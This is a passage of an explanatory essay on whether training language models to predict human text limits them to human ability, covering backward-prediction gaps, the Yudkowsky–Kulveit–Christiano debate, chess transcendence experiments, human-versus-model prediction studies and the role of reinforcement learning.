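Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the hardness of factoring. That would be right for very long primes, but these are small enough that a program can factor any of the products by trying at most 9,591 primes. There are also only 46 million possible pairs, so a large enough lookup table would work too. And the forward model had 6.6 bits of excess loss on multiplication, which is easy to compute, so excess loss in a trained network does not by itself show that a problem is hard.

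Their second kind of language has no hard direction at all. Each line contains a random string of bits x and a string y in which every bit is the sum of certain bits of x, with 1 + 1 = 0. The rule is *sparse* if each bit of y depends on only a few bits of x. A sparse rule usually has a denser inverse. With four bits, for example, the rule could be:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, y₃ = x₂ + x₃, y₄ = x₃ + x₄

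The string x = 1011 then gives y = 1110. Solving for x gives:

x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₁ + y₂, x₃ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃, x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄

The forward rule has seven terms on its right-hand sides and the inverse has ten. With 25 bits, the same pattern has 49 terms forward and 325 in the inverse.

A forward model has to learn sums of at most two bits. A backward model reads y and must first predict x₄, which is the parity of all four bits of y. With 25 bits, the first prediction would be the parity of all 25, and gradient descent has trouble learning parities of many bits. The remaining bits are easy because the model can use what it has already read: x₃ = x₄ + y₄, x₂ = x₃ + y₃ and so on. A backward model that never learned the long parity would have a loss only 1 bit per line above the optimum. A dense inverse can therefore cause a very small gap, like the one in natural text.

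Papadopoulos and colleagues checked the general claim on random 30-bit rules. As they added terms to the forward rule, the number of terms in the inverse rose much faster and levelled off at about 450, half of all possible terms. They also trained a 162-million-parameter network on 600,000 lines for each of several 25-bit rules. The network generally reached a lower loss on rules with fewer terms. The trend was unclear among the rules with the fewest terms, where in each run the network either learned the rule perfectly or got stuck on the last few terms.

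In another test, a forward and a backward model first learned a sparse 20-bit rule almost perfectly, which took the backward model much longer. The researchers then changed a few entries of the forward rule and trained both models for another 400 steps. The backward model's loss was then 2 percent higher than the forward model's after two changes, and about 5 percent higher after four or six. Each loss had a stated uncertainty of 2 to 4 percent, so this is weak evidence that forward models adapt faster.

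Sparsity explains why the two directions might differ in difficulty, but not why forward should be easier. To explain that, Papadopoulos and colleagues imagine Alice teaching Bob a new way of speaking through examples. Both predict forward, so Bob can learn it only if it is a sparse change to what he already knows about predicting forward. Carol, an alien who predicts backward, would usually face a denser change and have more trouble learning it. Over time, people would pass on the kinds of language that are easy to learn by predicting forward.

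This explanation is plausible, since people hear and produce speech in one direction, but it is untested on real languages. Nobody has measured how sparse the rules of French are in either direction, and the explanation does not show why the gap is much larger in French than in English.

### More data, better training or a real barrier

A gap of 1 or 2 percent between trained networks is no evidence that predicting natural text backward is hard in the way that inverting a hash is hard. Networks also did worse in one direction on eight steps of Rule 30, on products of five-digit primes and on sums of bits, yet in all three cases an ordinary program handles the harder direction quickly. Papadopoulos and colleagues leave open whether backward models of natural text cannot represent the better predictions or only have trouble learning them.

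Yin and colleagues blame the limited capacity of the models. A common formula for how loss falls with scale makes this explanation testable:

loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Finzi and colleagues list values for language models, including α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. If backward models only needed more parameters, N₀ would be larger for them, and the gap would shrink as the models grew. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gap would have fallen from 0.074 bits per token at 2 billion parameters to about 0.046 at 8 billion, but it stayed at 0.074.

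A need for more data fits that result better, because models of both sizes trained on the same 350 billion tokens. By the formula, a backward model would need about 2.1 times as much text to close the gap, and training both directions on ten times as much text would cut the gap to about 0.038 bits. These are rough estimates, because the constants come from other models and text. In the one test of longer training, Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their Greek models a second pass through the data, and the gap hardly changed. But a second pass provides no new text, so this test is weak evidence of what more data would do.

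If gradient descent is the obstacle, a better starting point should help. Researchers could train a backward model on easier material first, as Tao and Barkeshli did with pseudorandom numbers, and see whether the same network then reaches a lower loss on the same text. If the obstacle is too few serial steps, extra layers or written-out reasoning should narrow the gap even without more data.

Bayes' theorem allows a more direct test. A backward model predicts the first token of a passage last, from all the tokens after it. A forward model can make the same prediction indirectly, by trying each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as the first token and comparing the probabilities of the resulting passages. That takes 50,257 runs of the forward model, which is feasible for a sample of passages. If the indirect predictions had a lower loss than the backward model's, the data and a feasible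 amount of computation would be enough to do better, and the backward model's weakness on that token would come from its design or training.

Unlike all of these, a true barrier would make the gap level off above zero and stay there despite large increases in data, model size and reasoning. Even then, researchers could not tell from experiments whether the computation was impossible or needed a thousand times more resources than anyone had tried.

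Even if the gap closed, natural text could still contain tokens that no efficient model can predict. Pairs of hashes and plaintexts are probably so rare that even complete failure on them would add far too little to the average loss to show up in a comparison of forward and backward models.

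## Whether predicting human text limits a model to human ability

Yudkowsky wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to answer the intuitive argument that training a model to imitate human text cannot make it more capable than the people who wrote the text, because imitating people takes no ability that people lack. One commenter had heard this from skilled Google engineers, who thought that even huge networks "have to cap out at human-level intelligence" because people wrote the internet, until the example of the hashes changed their minds.

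Yudkowsky's two main critics, Kulveit and Christiano, also reject the argument, and Christiano expects a GPT to become much smarter than a human in the limit. They dispute Yudkowsky's further claim that GPT's task is "harder than being an actual human".

### Ranking two tasks

Kulveit objects that brains also have to predict, and that their task is just as endless when done perfectly. His example is a friend who helped analyse the data in which physicists found the Higgs boson. To do this, the friend's brain had to model what huge numbers of particle collisions would look like after passing through a complex set of detectors and computers.

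Any ranking therefore depends on how well each system has to do its task. Predicting retinal signals well enough to live as a typical person is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but Kulveit finds that comparison uninformative. At the levels that people and models actually reach, neither task is harder. People can't predict text as well as GPT-4, and GPT-4 couldn't live a human life. Failing at a task that another system can do doesn't prove much either. A phone can easily store a random 50,000-digit number that a person can't remember, but people can do many things that phones can't.

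Christiano adds that a nearly perfect score at evolution's task of spreading one's genes is probably harder to get than a nearly perfect log loss. He also thinks that reaching GPT-4's loss on text is probably much easier than matching human performance at the things people do.

Yudkowsky replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he meant only that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". This is true, and it is enough to refute the supposed ceiling at human ability, because if human abilities are not enough for the best predictions, better abilities can still lower the loss. But it doesn't show which task is harder, since being GPT-4 is not enough to live a human life either. The word "harder" also wrongly suggests that a system must be clever because its task is difficult. Kulveit illustrates this mistake by offering the reader a million dollars to prove P ≠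 NP in the next five minutes, since being given this extremely hard task doesn't make the reader smarter.

Yudkowsky also infers that, because the tasks differ, GPTs are unlikely to think as people do. Christiano expects the same. Kulveit thinks this depends on each system's architecture and limits, so a model could use the same methods as people for some problems and very different ones for others.

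### How an imitator can beat its authors

The argument for a ceiling is correct in one special case, stated as a theorem in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Suppose several experts answer the same questions equally often, and a model learns to give each answer exactly as often as the experts do. The model's average score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot exceed the best expert's.

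A model that predicts human text can outperform the people who wrote it if it always gives its most probable answer. Suppose chess players find the best move in some position 60 percent of the time and otherwise play one of eight weaker moves, each 5 percent of the time. A model that draws its moves at random from its predictions also finds the best move 60 percent of the time, while one that picks the most probable move finds it every time. Developers can choose anything between these two by setting the *temperature* τ, which raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the model plays the best move about 95 percent of the time.

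Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by training three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on the text of games from Lichess. The first network's data included only players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. Each network played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels. With the temperature close to zero, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 scores about 95 percent against one rated 1000. The third network did not surpass the players in its data, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues link to the data's lack of diversity.

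Choosing the most probable move works like a vote, so it removes only the errors that players do not share. If 60 percent of the players make the same mistake in a position, the model makes it every time. The result also compares the networks with the players who produced the training games, rather than with people in general. Lichess gives new players a rating of 1500, so the networks beat the players they were trained on but remain far below the best human players.

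Authors also differ in what they write about, so a model that imitates them can outperform each of them overall, even at normal temperature. Suppose a cryptographer and a lawyer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent in the other's, so each averages 60 percent over both fields. If the cryptographer writes 95 percent of the text on cryptography and the lawyer writes 95 percent of the text on law, a model that imitates this text exactly is right 87 percent of the time in each field. Kulveit calls GPT-4 "width superhuman" in a similar sense, because it models the writing of all humanity. He thinks humanity could still predict its own writing better if each person studied one other person in depth.

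In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such effects with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places. They trained GPT-2 on the paragraphs and asked it to complete facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model's most probable answer was right more than 80 percent of the time. Answers sampled at a temperature of 1 were about as accurate as the experts.

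Abreu and colleagues also consider questions that no single expert can answer. One expert may know which town a woman was born in, and another which country the town is in, but naming her country of birth requires both facts. They argue that a model can learn to combine such facts if doing so is simpler than memorising every combination.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer solved a task that provably cannot be solved by blending the examples in its training data. The experiment shows that the architecture can do more than blend examples, but not that any particular language model does.

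### The structure behind the data

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that predicting human text does limit a model to human ability, using chess as an example. A future GPT trained only on human games might learn to predict Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, at his best. The chess engine Stockfish would still easily beat it, because Stockfish's objective is to play well rather than to play like people. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, a user could start a record by stating that White wins and get superhuman play.

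A small calculation shows that this would help less than Shlomi suggests. Suppose that in some position, White plays move A in 90 percent of games and wins half of them, and plays move B in 10 percent and wins nine tenths of them. White then wins 54 percent of games overall. Among the games that White wins, the share with move B is

0.1 · 0.9 / 0.54 = 1/6.

If the record begins with the result, a win for White, a perfect predictor therefore still chooses A five times out of six. White's chance of winning rises only from 54 to about 57 percent. Lowering the temperature would reduce that chance, because the model would then always play A.

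The same predictor can be used to play much better chess. It gives White a 50 percent chance of winning after move A and a 90 percent chance after move B. A short program that compares these predictions would choose B every time, although few of the players do. So the training data contain enough information to play better than almost all of the players in them, but a model that only continues the game as they would does not use it to choose better moves.

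The pseudonymous writer Janus had made the general point in the 2022 essay "Simulators", which several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* discuss. In Janus's view, the limit on what a model can learn from a dataset is the structure of the world that the texts reveal together, rather than the ability of their most capable author. A model that has learned the rules of this world can apply them to people and situations that appear in no document.

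Janus's main example is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict sequences of actions along with the rewards they earn. It can perform well even if its training data show only random behaviour, as long as the user asks for a high reward. This is possible because random behaviour can still reveal how the environment works. Random walks through a town, for example, can together show which streets connect, even if none of them takes the shortest route to the station.

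Janus concedes that this knowledge may be hard to extract. A model that predicts people faithfully also repeats their mistakes where the text makes mistakes likely, so a user has to find a prompt whose likely continuation is also a good answer. Janus adds that prediction might stop short of general intelligence because some of the necessary predictions may be too difficult for such networks to learn, or because the text may contain too little information for others. Hashes are an extreme case of the first problem, and lottery numbers are an extreme case of the second.

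In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever rejected the idea that next-token prediction cannot surpass human performance. He argued that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and that the model could extrapolate even if no such person exists. But training does not check this extrapolation, because the loss depends only on texts that somebody wrote. When a novel contains the thoughts of an unmatched genius, an ordinary novelist has usually made them up, so a good predictor might answer Sutskever's question with a novelist's idea of genius.

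### Thinking in order to predict, or by way of predicting

Christiano separately asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say or by making that prediction. The training objective does not settle this. In the first case, a model could estimate how a court will rule and use the estimate to predict the news report. In the second, it could predict, sentence by sentence, what a lawyer would write while working through the case, and arrive at the ruling through the lawyer's steps.

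Christiano proposes a test in which researchers ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use. In 2023 Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. Direct prediction can use intuitions about news stories that people lack, but imitating human steps seemed the most useful way to apply models to most economically relevant work. Kulveit guessed that GPT-4 had found some of its clever methods independently and learned others from human text.

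Writing out steps also lets a transformer do more computation in sequence, so the second method could do better in this test for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would give the model worked steps of the same length that did not come from people, such as steps another network had developed by trial and error.

Even a model that thinks only by copying human steps can surpass the people it copies. It can take more steps than anyone has patience for, make fewer slips, and combine methods from more fields than any one person has studied. It would get stuck only on problems that need a kind of step nobody has written down. A model that thinks in order to predict could discover such a step if using the step lowered the loss and training could find it.

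Christiano is confident that a nearly perfect predictor would be smart in order to predict people, and would gain almost nothing from following the steps they take. But he expected AI to transform the world well before it came close to predicting that well, so his question is one for experiments.

### People and models at the same task

Researchers can also test whether human ability limits models at next-token prediction itself. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran two such experiments with ordinary web pages, reported in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*.

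In the first, 60 people read random passages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the right answer. The participants were staff and advisors of the researchers' laboratory and members of an online group. They made 18,530 guesses in all and were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, was right 56 percent of the time on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, were right between 26 and 32 percent of the time.

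Part of the gap may come from the tokens, which often split words in unfamiliar places. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62 percent of the total, the gap was considerably smaller. They could not tell whether this was because people have trouble with word fragments or because the filter removed many rare names, which models know better. An earlier study they cite used a podcast transcript and found a smaller difference, 28 percent for a group of 50 people and 36 percent for GPT-2.

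Models train to minimize log loss, not to maximize the number of correct guesses, so the second experiment estimated people's log loss. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but the loss can be calculated from how likely a person thinks each wrong token is relative to the right one. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and a person thinks that one wrong token is twice as likely as the right one and the other is as likely as the right one. The right token then has a probability of 1/(1 + 2 + 1) = 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits.

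Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people the beginnings of web pages, each with two candidates for the next token, one real and one from a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The participants rated how likely the first candidate was on an eleven-step scale from 1 to 99 percent. Based on 1,640 of these ratings, people had a higher loss than the model.

This result is less reliable than the first. The calculation assumes that all people give the same probabilities, and it covers only 120 real tokens. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand. Log loss also penalizes overconfidence heavily, so a person with a good sense of what comes next could score badly by answering 99 percent too often.

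*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the forum post that first described the experiments, notes that its results conflict with Shannon's. He estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, or about 2.7 to 5.9 bits per token, which is better than these participants achieved. But Shannon used a different text, and his method used only the order of a person's guesses, so it did not penalize poor calibration. It is therefore uncertain how much worse humans are than the models in log loss. The models clearly outperformed humans in the first experiment, which did not depend on calibration.

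Newer evidence comes from reading times. People slow down at words they do not expect, so psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. Until about 2022, models with a lower loss explained reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that this relationship has since reversed, because the stronger models predict words that readers do not expect.

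Oh and Linzen trace this mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas the model Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore more likely than a typical reader to predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace. Transformers also have access to the exact wording of earlier pages. When a long passage occurs twice in a text, transformers predict the second occurrence almost perfectly, unlike people. Some of the evidence for this explanation is correlational, but in experiments, restricting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions more like those of human readers.

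Training on next-token prediction thus produced small networks that are better than individual people at predicting the next token. If this advantage comes mostly from memory, however, it is weak evidence that such training leads to superhuman reasoning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the same reservation and adds that a superhuman predictor could still be poor at planning.

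### Good predictions and bad writing

GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the tasks. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to spread its probability over all of them. To do that well, it must use its limited capacity on many details that no reader would notice.

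The loss also gives every token the same weight. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People would test a model on the name of the country, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much towards the loss. Suppose that, on a solution to a mathematics problem, a model's loss is half a bit lower than a person's on each of 995 routine tokens and 10 bits higher on each of the five tokens that contain the key idea. Its total loss is then about 450 bits lower, even though it missed the key idea.

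Generating text is also harder than predicting it because the model has to continue its own text, mistakes included. During next-token training, the text so far always comes from the data. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* used this difference to explain why the AI researcher Yann LeCun considered such models doomed. If each step goes wrong with probability e, a text of n steps is free of errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is 37 percent after 100 steps but only 0.004 percent after 1,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of text the model can write with the same chance of avoiding errors. The commenter pointed out that ChatGPT could not get through a game of chess against Stockfish without making an illegal move.

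The formula assumes that a model never corrects its errors. Other commenters replied that people make mistakes all the time and fix them, and that ChatGPT's answers improved when they asked it to check or rewrite them. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 20 percent chance of repairing it. The chance that the text contains an unrepaired error then levels off at about 5 percent, however long the text gets. Whether errors build up in long texts therefore depends on how well a model notices and corrects its mistakes, which its average loss on human text does not measure.

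### What the models of 2026 add

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis; *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gives Anthropic's algorithm. On 23 November, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP; Computational Complexity's post *VP ≠ VNP* explains Anthropic's result. Both questions had been open, so the models' training text did not contain the answers. A system first trained to predict human text can therefore come to solve problems that the people who wrote the text had not solved. These results also count against LeCun's argument that errors pile up in long outputs, because a long proof fails if they do.

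They provide much less evidence about next-token prediction alone. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers whether or not a person would have written them, and the models reason at length before they answer. Reinforcement learning can surpass people without any human examples, as the chess program AlphaZero did by playing against itself. It can also bring out what a model has already learned, as in the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues. A correct proof from a finished model does not show whether reinforcement learning added the ability or brought out one the model already had.

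A newer, more cautious version of the ceiling claim therefore survives. In 2025 the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that imitating people is unlikely by itself to lead to superhuman intelligence across many important fields, and that AI systems need to learn from their own experience. In mathematics, coding and science, they wrote, the knowledge that can be gained from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit", as quoted by Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. Results from models trained on both human data and their own experience cannot refute this claim, because it concerns imitation alone.

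Comparisons between kinds of models do not separate the causes either, unless researchers design them to. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compares models with 50 people in a game where players collect evidence and then draw a conclusion. With extended reasoning, models matched or exceeded people at drawing conclusions, but not at choosing which evidence to collect. Models in the "base" group had to answer with a single token, while those in another group could write up to 500 tokens of reasoning. A difference between these groups could therefore come from answer length as well as training.

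A more direct test would use a network that has completed next-token training but has had no reinforcement learning. Researchers could have it try many times to prove a theorem that is not in its training data, then use a proof checker to find any correct proofs. If one attempt in a million succeeded, the checker's selection would have contributed only about 20 bits, since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20. A long proof takes thousands of bits to specify, so nearly all of that information would have come from the network. Repeated failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might succeed with more attempts or a better prompt. The training data would also have to exclude text written by earlier AI models, since otherwise a success would not show what a model can learn from human writing alone.
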